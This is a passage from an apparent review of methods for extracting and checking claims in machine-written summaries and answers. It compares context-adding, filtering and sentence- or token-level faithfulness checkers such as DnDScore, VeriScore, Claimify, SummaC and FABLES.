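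The evidence that molecular facts are better balanced comes from a much smaller sample, a manual inspection of 25 claims. Of the molecular versions, 13 were clear without being overloaded, compared with 6 of SAFE's and 4 of the simple prompt's. SAFE left 19 ambiguous, and the simple prompt overloaded 14. The experiment supports adding context when names are ambiguous, but it is weak evidence that one rewriting method is better than another.

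### Why splitting and adding context conflict

Adding context to a claim makes it larger again and can undo the split. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) shows this with an inaccurate biography of Quentin Tarantino that calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The result depends on whether the extractor adds context and, if so, whether it does this before or after splitting.

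| Procedure | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director (yes); he worked in 1930s cinema (no); he was highly influential in directing (yes) | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director (no); he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director (no); he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s (no) | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker (yes); he was an influential director (yes); he worked in 1930s cinema (no); he was highly influential in directing (yes) | 3 of 4 |

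In the second row, every claim repeats the wrong decade. In the third, the extractor added his nationality and profession to the sentence, then split them off as a new claim. The same claim also comes from another sentence in the biography, so counting it twice raises the score.

The DnDScore method keeps two versions of each claim. In a single prompt, GPT-4o mini splits a sentence into small claims and writes a version of each one with context. The checker, a small Llama model, then receives the source document and both versions. It uses the longer version as context and checks only whether the small claim is true. In the Tarantino example, the longer version would identify "He" as Tarantino, but the checker would not have to confirm the 1930s to accept that he was a director.

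Wanner and colleagues tested this on the FActScore biographies written by 12 language models and on long answers to questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows the average share of supported claims for the same set of claims in each column.

| What the checker judged | Biographies | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim alone | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| Claim with context added | 47.7% | 77.9% |
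| Small claim, with the longer version as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

The text was the same in every row, so a higher score is not in itself an improvement. On the biographies, showing the checker the context changed 17% of the verdicts on small claims, nearly all from unsupported to supported. Many of these changes were probably right, since a checker cannot confirm a statement about an unidentified "she". But the prompt also presents the text's own statement as context, which a model may mistake for evidence.

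Wanner and colleagues had an annotator judge 100 claims from the long answers, choosing cases where adding context had changed the verdict. The annotator agreed with 16% of the verdicts on small claims alone, 77% of those on claims with added context, and 76% of those from DnDScore, which shows the checker both versions. The annotator also considered 54% of the small claims clear enough to judge, against 88% of the longer ones. Because the sample was chosen to contain difficult cases, these percentages don't estimate accuracy on ordinary claims. The results support adding context, but they don't show a further benefit from giving the checker both versions.

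The order of the steps also affected how the models ranked. When the extractor added context before splitting and the checker was given the whole rewritten sentence, the average score for the biographies rose to 61.5%. ChatGPT came fourth of the 12 models this way, but second when the checker was given only small claims.

Fact-checking research also supports letting a checker see the full statement. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had three small open models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part separately. Compared with checking the claim directly, this lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 27.6 percentage points. Going back to the full claim before the final verdict recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. Ordinary claim extraction may lose less accuracy, because it is less rigid than these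 fixed categories.

### Core statements with qualifiers

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to keep context without merging everything into one sentence. Their extractor writes each fact as a base triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. It then attaches any details that limit the statement as separate qualifiers. For the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the result is:

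- **Base triple:** France – has population of – 64.5 million
- **Qualifiers:** the year 2026; the exclusion of overseas departments

The checker receives the whole structure, so it can look for the right population figure, and it marks each part that the evidence does not support. A fact with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, so the French example would score 2/3 if only the year were wrong. A method that treats the sentence as one claim would score it 0. Repeated units count only once, which avoids the duplication in the Tarantino example.

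A qualifier has to modify the base triple. A person's birthplace, for example, should be a separate fact if it has nothing to do with the award in the triple. In the FActScore biographies, 44% of the extracted facts had at least one qualifier.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, and VeriScore, which writes sentences that keep their modifiers. They used ChatGPT biographies and 200 longer GPT-4 answers from LongFact, a collection that covers subjects such as psychology and virology. Two language models judged whether the original text supported each claim (entailment) and whether the claim made sense alone (decontextualization). The table gives the results from one judge, Qwen3.5.

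| Extractor | Entailed, biographies | Entailed, LongFact | Stands alone, biographies | Stands alone, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.6% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 95.4% |

TriQua had the highest entailment rate on LongFact, where plain triples did much worse. VeriScore's claims were more likely than TriQua's to stand alone on both sets of texts, and TriQua came last on this measure on the biographies. The second judge, GLM-5, ranked the methods in the same order in all these comparisons. Liu and colleagues found by inspection that VeriScore sometimes made its claims stand alone by adding information that was not in the text.

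The entailment test allows an extractor to drop dates and places if the main statement stays the same, so high entailment doesn't show that the claims kept them all. The test does fail a claim that drops a condition, such as one that promises all customers a refund when it applies only to those who cancel within a week.

Scoring the parts separately brought the results slightly closer to human scores. On the biographies, with Qwen3.5 as the extractor and checker, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when each triple and its qualifiers counted as a single claim. However, the human scores were averages over atomic facts, which favours a measure that counts small units.

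### Objections to adding context

An extractor that adds context can add facts that the summary never stated. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the small claim "He began his wrestling career" referred to the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the version with context gave him another wrestler's real name. A checker that judged only the longer version rejected it, although the career claim was true. DnDScore accepted the small claim despite the wrong name, which is the main argument for keeping both versions.

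Extractors can also restrict where context comes from. The DnDScore prompt instructs the model to use only the paragraph, but the model may still add outside information. Comparing each rewritten claim with the full summary could catch these additions. The comparison needs the full summary, not just the claim's original sentence, because legitimate context often comes from other sentences.

A larger claim can also be partly right. Suppose an extractor turned the petition claim in the pool summary into "200 residents signed a petition against closing the pool, which needs £3 million of repairs", and the petition is real but the cost is wrong. Minimality would remove the cost, since readers don't need it to identify the pool. When the context is essential, TriQua can give partial credit. FABLES, a study of book summaries, combines a prompt that keeps context with a "partial support" label.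 The problem matters less under the strict rule, because the summary contains an error either way.

Giving partial credit still requires the checker to judge every part fairly. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that both the human label and a direct check of the whole claim had accepted. TriQua's checker was too strict or made a mistake in 20 cases, and the extractor distorted the claim in 4. But in 23 cases the original claim was flawed, and TriQua detected a faulty part that the direct check had missed.

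Resolving some references also takes outside knowledge. The molecular method can detect that a name is ambiguous only if the model's knowledge includes both people who share it. Gunjal and Durrett limit this dependence by using the model's knowledge to choose the kind of detail to add and taking the detail itself from the text. Their method still performed poorly where a biography switched from one person to another with the same name. Giving the model the correct identities from Wikipedia considerably improved accuracy in these cases.

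Adding context to a claim can defeat the purpose of a faithfulness check, because the extractor might clarify something the summary left vague. The prompts in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) let the extractor answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing, and a second prompt tests whether the claims stand alone without using external knowledge. This avoids invented context, but errors in any sentence the extractor gives up on go unchecked. A less demanding test would check only whether the missing context could change the verdict.

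## The case for extracting only what can be verified

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) use the sentence "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" to show what happens when an extractor turns every sentence into claims. The sentence explains a plant pigment by analogy, and no added context would make it true or false. The checker still has to give it a verdict, which counts towards the score.

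Suppose an answer makes eight factual claims and six of them are right, a score of 75%. If the extractor also returns four opinions or analogies that no evidence supports, the score falls to 6/12, or 50%. Vague remarks can raise the score instead. "All My Sons has key themes", which another extractor returned as a claim, is true of almost any play, and four claims like it would bring the score to 10/12, or 83%. The answer itself is equally accurate in all three cases. Under the strict rule, a single opinion could make the whole text fail. Song and colleagues therefore want the extractor to leave out opinions, advice and vague remarks, so some of its omissions are deliberate.

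### How VeriScore selects claims

VeriScore scores long machine-written answers against Google Search results. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with every modifier that helps identify the real-world people, things or events it refers to. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding Nvidia in California in 1993. A state is a condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts.

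A claim can have several parts, like the Nvidia claim, which combines the founding, the place and the year. The checker should accept it only if the search results support all three and contradict none. Song and colleagues don't require claims to be atomic, because splitting some statements loses part of their meaning. For example, one sentence says that winning a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Separate evidence of the win and the reputation wouldn't show that the win strengthened the reputation. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one, and it doesn't settle whether this sentence describes one state or an event and two states.

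The extractor goes through the text one sentence at a time. Its prompt marks the current sentence and includes up to three sentences before it and one after. The model takes claims only from the marked sentence and uses the others to replace pronouns and fill in missing names, dates and places. If the text answers a question, the prompt also includes the question. If it doesn't, and the paragraph has more than five sentences, the prompt includes the paragraph's first sentence. When the marked sentence contains only advice, fiction or opinion, the model should answer that there is no verifiable claim.

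The final score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that the search results support, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of text, as the median number of claims in the answers from all the models under test. If an answer has 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and K is 16, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its score is about 0.62. Adding opinions to an answer doesn't raise its score, because they add no claims. But the formula favours long answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it would penalize a short summary even if every statement in it were faithful.

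To check that the extractor was selective, Song and colleagues ran it on responses to 200 prompts of each type. It found an average of 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in ordinary chatbot conversations and 0.03 in short stories. They wanted a low figure for stories, since fiction makes few claims about the real world. But the same definition of a verifiable claim, applied literally, would leave little to check in a summary of a novel's plot.

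### The comparison with SAFE

Song and colleagues compared their extractor with the one in SAFE, which reuses FActScore's prompt almost unchanged and then rewrites the claims to stand alone. They took 15 texts from each of eight collections, including biographies, web pages, forum answers and stories. For each text, three annotators saw both lists of claims and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The annotators chose SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements, and hesitated over 19 of those. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts.

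The preference is clear, but the annotators were judging the quality that Song and colleagues had designed VeriScore to have. The comparison also left out SAFE's last step, which is meant to discard claims irrelevant to the question. In a separate check on five texts, this step removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. Including it would probably have shortened SAFE's lists but also removed some good claims.

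Even the claims that VeriScore keeps are often hard to verify. Annotators compared 320 of them with search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and left 42% undecided. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the undecided claims and found support for one and weak evidence against another. The extractor also let through some vague claims, such as one that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so vague claims that get past the extractor still lower the score. A summary checker has the source document, which should leave fewer claims undecided.

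### Claimify's three stages

Metropolitansky and Larson make the filtering a separate step in Claimify, their extraction method. They define a factual claim as one that evidence could objectively show to be true or false. It must also be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Claimify takes a question and a chatbot's answer, and uses a language model to put each sentence of the answer through three stages.

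The first stage, selection, keeps, trims or drops each sentence. One sentence described how the styles of Islamic calligraphy had varied between periods and places, and added that this reflected "the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". The model kept the description of the styles and cut the remark as interpretation.

In the second stage, disambiguation, the model checks the sentence for words that could refer to more than one thing and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It then assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the surrounding sentences. If they would, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If they wouldn't, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

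Claimify discarded a sentence that cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best potential solutions to the climate crisis. The sentence also included a forecast that solar could become the main source of US electricity "as early as 10 years from now". The model couldn't determine when the ten years began, or whether the forecast came from CNN or the writer. Neither ambiguity affects the claim about CNN's view of solar power as a climate solution, but Claimify dropped that claim too. Discarding ambiguous sentences prevents the extractor from guessing and producing a claim the text never made. In a faithfulness check, however, it would also miss a clear error in the same sentence as an ambiguous phrase. The extractor could instead keep the clear part and drop only the claims that depend on how the ambiguity is resolved.

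The third stage, decomposition, splits what remains into claims that stand alone. The model puts anything it has inferred from the context in square brackets, so a checker can see that those details are less certain to reflect what the text said. For example, in an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

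People need practice to agree on what counts as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences in chatbot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements. It reached 0.86 on the sentences where both annotators felt confident. Under the annotation guidelines, a sentence introducing or concluding a passage usually contains no factual claim. That rule suits an answer whose conclusion only repeats the details, but a summary's conclusion may be the only part that states the source's overall message.

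### Conflicting instructions in 2026

Summarization papers from 2026 differ on whether to filter. The prompts in LOOMSUM and MaxIM forbid the extractor to leave out factual content. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026), which studies summaries of the latest part of a long conversation, instructs the extractor to leave out subjective statements.

| Work | Summaries of | Instruction to the extractor |
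|---|---|---|
| *LOOMSUM* | Financial texts and tables | "Extract all factual claims" |
| *MaxIM* | Scientific papers and conversations, updated as new text arrives | "Do NOT omit any factual information from the passage" |
| Min and Song | Chats and workplace discussions | "Exclude non-verifiable or subjective statements" |

The conflict depends partly on what "factual" means. The LOOMSUM prompt has a category for claims that contain only analysis, including explanations, interpretations and statements of uncertainty, so it covers more than bare facts. The MaxIM prompt doesn't define "factual", so the model has to decide whether a vague remark qualifies. If the model keeps a remark that the source doesn't support, the checker should label it "neutral", which covers ungrounded claims and assumptions.

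Min and Song's instruction would probably remove the pool summary's closing remark about small towns, while LOOMSUM's would probably keep it as analysis. With single-fact claims and the averaging rule, the summary would then score 0.89 under the first instruction and 0.80 under the second. Scores from papers with different instructions are therefore hard to compare, even if the papers use the same checker.

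Min and Song's definition of "verifiable" suits summaries better than VeriScore's because it requires that a claim can be checked against the conversation rather than against the world. But their extractor receives only the summary. Their example of a statement to exclude is "the discussion was productive", unless the summary gives verifiable evidence for it. Suppose a summary describes a meeting as productive when everyone there called it a waste of time. The conversation contradicts the summary, but the extractor would remove the statement before the checker could catch the error.

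### What the filter misses in summaries

Opinions and advice may be neither true nor false, but a source can still support or contradict them. For example, a hospital leaflet might tell patients to keep taking a medicine before surgery, while a summary of it says "Patients should stop taking the medicine before surgery". VeriScore and Claimify both treat advice as unverifiable, so they would drop this sentence and leave a dangerous error unchecked. If the summary had made the same error in the words "The leaflet advises patients to stop taking the medicine", an extractor would have good reason to keep the sentence, because it reports what a document says.

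Generic statements, which contain little specific content, raise a similar problem. "All My Sons has key themes" is too empty to mislead anyone. But a summary might say that Arthur Miller's play celebrates putting one's family before everyone else, and an extractor could drop that statement as interpretation even though it gets the play badly wrong. In the play, a factory owner who shipped faulty aircraft parts defends himself by saying he did it for his family, and finally accepts that the pilots who died were his sons too. Readers in the FABLES study did find false claims about themes in book summaries.

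A summary can misrepresent a report's overall message in the same way. Suppose a report finds that a training scheme raised employment in two towns out of ten, and concludes that it failed. A summary gives the correct figures for the two towns and ends with "Overall, the scheme has been a success". If the extractor drops the last sentence as an opinion, every remaining claim passes and the summary scores 100%, although a reader would believe the opposite of what the report concluded.

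Supporters of filtering can reply that statements like these need a different kind of judgement from factual claims. A reader can check a date or a price against one sentence of the source, but judging a theme requires the whole book, and careful readers may disagree about it. Averaging the two kinds of verdict would also give a mistaken theme the same weight as a mistaken date. On this view, the faithfulness score should cover only factual claims, and whether the summary represents the source fairly should be assessed separately. This is reasonable, but someone then has to make the second assessment, and VeriScore and Claimify have no step for it because their designers built them for fact-checking rather than for summaries.

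LOOMSUM partly follows this approach by using different tests for different claims. Its Numeric Grounding test checks whether a figure is right and belongs to the right company, measure and period. Its Analysis Support test checks whether the evidence justifies a trend, comparison or explanation, and scores plausible interpretations lower if the source doesn't state them. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 three times, and the claim's score is the average of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The scores from both tests still go into one overall average, so the weighting problem remains.

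The human ratings for LOOMSUM give limited support to the idea that interpretations are harder to judge. All three annotators gave the same rating to 72% of the claims rated for Analysis Support and about 70% of those rated for Numeric Grounding. After correction for chance, however, agreement was lower for analysis (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48) than for figures (0.60). The analysis claims were mostly explanations of financial results, which a few passages can confirm. The annotators and the model saw only selected evidence for each claim, which might not be enough to judge the message of a whole report.

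*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) splits a summary into clause-sized claims and discards opinions and judgements. Two small models check the claims that can be checked directly against the source. For claims that require inference, a larger language model gathers supporting facts, writes out the reasoning from premises to conclusion and checks it step by step. The summary passes only if every remaining claim passes.

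Oomen and colleagues tested the system on four sets of summaries and one set of Wikipedia sentences. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, was 74.6% with both routes, 72.6% with only the reasoning route, and 67.2% with only the direct route. Different claims therefore seem to benefit from different checks, although part of the drop to 67.2% may come from losing the stronger model rather than the reasoning steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding opinions. A claim about a play's theme might well need the reasoning route, but would never reach it if the system had first classed the claim as a judgement.

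A filter would be safer for summaries if it tested whether the source could support or contradict a statement, rather than whether the statement is objective. It would then keep advice and many claims about themes and overall messages, and drop only remarks as empty as "has key themes". Claimify already labels the sentences it drops as either unverifiable or impossible to disambiguate. Researchers who use a filter like this on summaries could report how many sentences received each label and give those sentences to someone who has read the whole source.

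## The case for checking sentences or words without rewriting them

Some researchers don't use an extractor. Their checkers label every sentence or word of the summary as written, so they cover the whole summary and no rewriting can introduce a new error. In the pool summary, a checker would label the closing remark about small towns like any other sentence, and it could still judge the word "because."

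Checking the original text also takes less computation. A claim-based procedure usually calls a language model to write the claims and then checks each one separately, whereas a small classifier can label all the words of a summary in one pass. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reports a speed of 30 to 60 texts per second on a single graphics processor. Splitting may also be becoming less necessary, because small claims help a checker that can't handle several facts at once, but a stronger checker may be able to handle the full sentence.

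### Sentence pairs in SummaC

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) applies an entailment model to every pair of source and summary sentences. This produces a table of the probabilities that each source sentence implies each summary sentence. The paper's example has four source sentences and three summary sentences.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
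| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the method, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest value in each column and averages them: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985. When the entailment model was given the whole document and summary at once, it scored the summary 0.91 and missed the error.

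A single bad prediction can distort the highest value, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every value in the column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. With only five ranges, the counts for the first column would be 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores.

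On six collections of news summaries, SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. The best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers from the summary and the source, scored 69.4%. That method processed about 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430.

How much checking sentence by sentence helped depended on the entailment model. With a model trained on one standard dataset, the accuracy of SummaC-ZS rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on a second dataset, accuracy was 72.1% in both cases. This fits the argument that better checkers need less splitting.

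Comparing single sentences works less well when a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the source, because neither source sentence supports all of it. Laban and colleagues also tried dividing the source into two-sentence blocks, which raised SummaC-Conv's accuracy slightly, to 74.7%.

### Units smaller than a sentence

Other methods label parts of a sentence but keep its wording. The table shows how three of them would label the pool summary's second sentence, "Repairs would cost £3 million, and 200 residents had signed a petition against the closure", if every verdict were right.

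| Unit | What gets a label | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency arc | Pairs of grammatically linked words, such as cost–repairs, cost–£3 million and residents–200 | cost–£3 million |
| Proposition | "Repairs would cost £3 million"; "200 residents had signed a petition against the closure" | The first proposition |
| Token | Each word, part of a word or punctuation mark | "£3 million", or perhaps only "3" |

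A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. Each link is called an arc. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) trained a model that takes the source and the generated sentence together and estimates whether the source supports each arc. They define a sentence as unfaithful if any arc is unsupported, but they used the average score across arcs because the minimum gave very unstable results. If "£3 million" counts as one word, the pool sentence has seven main arcs and the source supports all but one, so its average score is 6/7 = 0.86.

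They tested the arc model on 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. It ranked the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for a model trained on the same texts that judged whole sentences. But on Laban and colleagues' six collections, its accuracy was only 64.2%, well below both versions of SummaC.

*PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger unit, the proposition, which it represents as a set of words from the sentence. The words need not be adjacent, and a word can belong to several propositions. One of its sentences describes the art collection of "The Andy Warhol Museum in his hometown, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania". The words "Andy Warhol", "hometown" and "Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania" form a proposition that the source supports, even though the source doesn't mention the museum.

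Their method locates errors by taking the words in unsupported propositions and removing any that also appear in supported ones. In the pool sentence, this would flag "Repairs would cost £3 million", although the source supports the claim that repairs would cost something.

LettuceDetect labels tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes as units. It takes the source and the generated text together as input, estimates the probability that each generated token is unsupported, and joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. In the pool sentence, the span should include the "3".

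Only some of these units guarantee complete coverage. When the units are tokens, every one gets a label. Goyal and Durrett, who check arcs, skip those that attach articles, auxiliary verbs such as "would", and words such as "because", though they keep the arc between the two clauses that "because" joins. In PropSegmEnt, a model chooses the propositions, and it can leave words out but can't add any. Even sentences can cause trouble if a program splits the text badly. Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label every sentence in 25 summaries from each of four collections. In three collections, 2–11% of the sentences were fragments or too unclear to label, but in the fourth, 54% were.

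### Results on summaries

The usual test for span detectors is RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 machine-written texts in which people marked the unsupported passages. It includes answers to questions, business reviews and news summaries. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on RAGTruth, including its own model and RL4HS, another detector that was trained by trial and error with rewards for finding the right spans. In the table, precision is the share of flagged characters that the annotators also marked, and recall means error recall, measured here as the share of marked characters that the detector flagged.

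| Detector, news summaries only | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 24.9% | 68.4% | 36.5% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| o3, prompted | 40.7% | 60.1% | 48.5% |
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 70.1% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 64.2% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 and o3, general models that are no longer current, found more of the marked text than the specialized detectors did, but they also flagged much that nobody had marked. The specialized detectors were more cautious and missed about half of the marked text or more. A detector can therefore label every word and still miss errors.

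Some apparent false alarms may be real errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that when annotators rechecked 408 of the RAGTruth answers and summaries, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Against the new labels, LettuceDetect's precision was 91.2%, but its recall was only 13.5%.

Yu and colleagues also provide evidence against checking the text directly. Their system extracts claims, checks them against sections of the source and then against the whole source, and maps the verdicts back to the text. On the relabelled texts it had a span F1 of 40.4%, compared with 8.1% when they prompted the same model, GPT-4o mini, to mark the unsupported spans. The gap was much smaller for deciding whether a text contained any error (77.6% against 72.7%). The direct prompt also did not include the section-by-section search, so splitting may not explain all of the improvement.

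Results from Oomen and colleagues favour direct checking when the task is only to accept or reject a text. They tested HalluTree, their claim-splitting system, on five collections. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a model trained to give a single verdict, had an average balanced accuracy of 76.1% on these collections, compared with 74.6% for HalluTree and 68.1% for LettuceDetect. The systems use different models and also check different units of text, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

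### Where an error begins and ends

In the pool summary, an annotator could reasonably mark "3", "£3 million" or "would cost £3 million", and the choice has a large effect on scores. If the annotator marks all ten characters of "£3 million" and the detector flags only the "3", its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. The detector found the error but scores little better than if it had missed it. Dong and colleagues found that such sudden drops on short spans also made training unstable.

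Most errors are phrases rather than single words. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), the median marked span in RAGTruth is five tokens long, and only 10.5% of marked spans are a single token.

People agree only moderately about exactly which words to mark. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked unsupported passages in 100 long answers. They agreed on about 80% of characters, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.58. An automatic labelling system matched their final labels much better by sentence (F1 of 0.87) than by span (0.57). In *PropSegmEnt*, raters' agreement on a similar measure was 0.84 for whether the source supported a proposition, but only 0.63 for which words belonged to it, even when both had identified the proposition.

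In *MisSpans* (2026), a study of fake news, annotators struggled to choose between one long span and several short ones, and either choice was often defensible. Agreement was much higher when overlapping spans counted as a match.

Careless annotation is another problem. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the people who marked errors in short summaries passed the attention checks. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marked spans found no error in slightly over half. Labeling whole sentences avoids disagreement over where an error starts and ends, and looser matching reduces it for spans, but neither helps if the annotator marks text that contains no error.

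### Objections and replies

A sentence label doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong, and many sentences are only partly supported. In PropSegmEnt, which pairs news or Wikipedia documents on the same topic, 74% of the sentences with any support had only partial support. But a person correcting a summary can reread a flagged sentence with little effort. An automatic system could check sentences first and then look for the faulty words only in those that fail, although it would miss any error in a sentence that passed.

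Enoki tries to provide both a statement to check and its location in the text. It extracts facts, keeps their key words linked to the text, and adds detail in steps. If the source supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", Enoki flags "northern". But this requires an extraction step again, which risks omissions, as Rykov and colleagues acknowledge.

Labeling individual words is a poor way to mark false relations. If the council had closed the pool for some other reason, every word in "because engineers had found cracks in its roof" could still match the source. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, give an example about two American employment laws, the ADA and the FEHA. The source applies the ADA to employers with four to fifteen employees. The generated text applies the FEHA to employers in that range and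 the ADA to employers with "twenty or more". Yamada and Arase want a detector to flag "twenty", but "four to fifteen" is also wrong because it now describes the wrong law.

Their detector hides each word of the generated text and tries to recover it from the source, on the assumption that unsupported words are harder to recover. In a manual check, it misjudged 12 of 71 words that had no basis in the source, but 32 of 41 that contradicted the source. The sample is small, and not all of the contradictions are false relations. Still, the result suggests that related words in the source can cause a detector to make mistakes.

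Arcs handle relations better, since each one connects two words. Goyal and Durrett found that their model was relatively good at detecting a verb with the wrong subject or object, but less good at recognizing harmless synonyms. A sentence-level checker can also judge the "because" if it evaluates the connection as well as the facts on either side.

Oomen and colleagues add that highlighted words can't show the reasoning behind a verdict. If a summary draws a conclusion from three facts in different parts of the source, the missing step isn't in the summary's text, so there is nothing to highlight. A checker could explain its verdict separately, but that would take extra work.

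Sentences left in their original wording also contain pronouns, which can be ambiguous out of context. SummaC compares sentences in isolation, so "She resigned in May" could match a source sentence about the wrong woman. Rykov and colleagues tested whether replacing pronouns with names helped the rule-based version of Enoki. The replacement raised the span score on RAGTruth answers by 3 points, but on three other collections it changed the score by between −0.6 and +0.3 points, partly because the program sometimes chose the wrong name. A safer option is to give the checker the whole summary and mark the sentence to judge, which supplies the context without changing the text.

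## What readers found missing from extracted claims

Finding out what an extractor has dropped requires comparing its claims with the summary. Researchers who did this for book summaries found small losses and considered them harmless, but their published examples suggest that some were more serious.

### A study of book summaries

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) wanted people to judge summaries of whole books. They avoided famous books, because language models had probably seen summaries of them during training, and recruited 14 people who had recently read new books for pleasure. The 26 books taken from these readers' lists were nearly all novels, mostly from 2023 or 2024, and averaged about 121,000 tokens.

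In February 2024, five language models summarized each of 26 books, producing 130 summaries. GPT-4 then split these into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. For each book, one reader judged all five sets of claims and could search the full text. This took the reader about 11 hours.

The extraction prompt produces the larger kind of claim, which keeps its context. It instructs GPT-4 to make each claim understandable without the rest of the summary, to use names instead of pronouns, and to include the relevant time, place and cause "whenever possible". A claim can be up to two sentences long. Unlike the LOOMSUM and MaxIM prompts, it doesn't require the claims to cover everything in the summary.

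| Summaries by | Claims | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 594 | 528 | 40 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 682 | 534 | 108 | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 563 | 437 | 68 | 43 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 604 | 432 | 79 | 68 | 25 |
| Mixtral | 715 | 491 | 122 | 83 | 19 |
| All | 3,158 | 2,422 | 417 | 248 | 71 |

Readers chose "partial support" for 13.2% of the claims and "unfaithful" for 7.9%. A high rate of partial support is expected with larger claims. The share of supported claims is 77% if partly supported claims count as unsupported and 90% if they count as supported. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62).

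Kim and colleagues also checked 100 random claims against the summaries and found nothing added or distorted. That is a precision of 100%, but precision doesn't measure what GPT-4 left out.

### The audit of 20 summaries

Kim and colleagues measured omissions by comparing 20 of the summaries with the claims GPT-4 had extracted from them. The summaries had 371 sentences and yielded 450 claims. GPT-4 had omitted 3.8% of the sentences, which implies about 14. Of these, 85.7% (about 12) were generic statements and 14.3% (about 2) were minor details. The researchers also noticed some missing clauses but didn't count them, and they remark that recall is hard to calculate when the unit could be a sentence, a clause or a word.

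Their example of a generic statement is "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters". They argue that losing it has few consequences because other claims cover the same events in more detail. Their example of a minor detail concerns Altha, a seventeenth-century woman tried for witchcraft because of her gift for healing. GPT-4 left out a short clause saying that her village misunderstood her abilities, which explains how healing people led to the charge.

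They also point out that none of the losses led readers to complain about missing events, wrong chronology or factual errors. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 dropped no major plot points from the 20 summaries, because readers did notice large gaps. One complained that a summary never revealed that the characters Carver and Roman were the same person.

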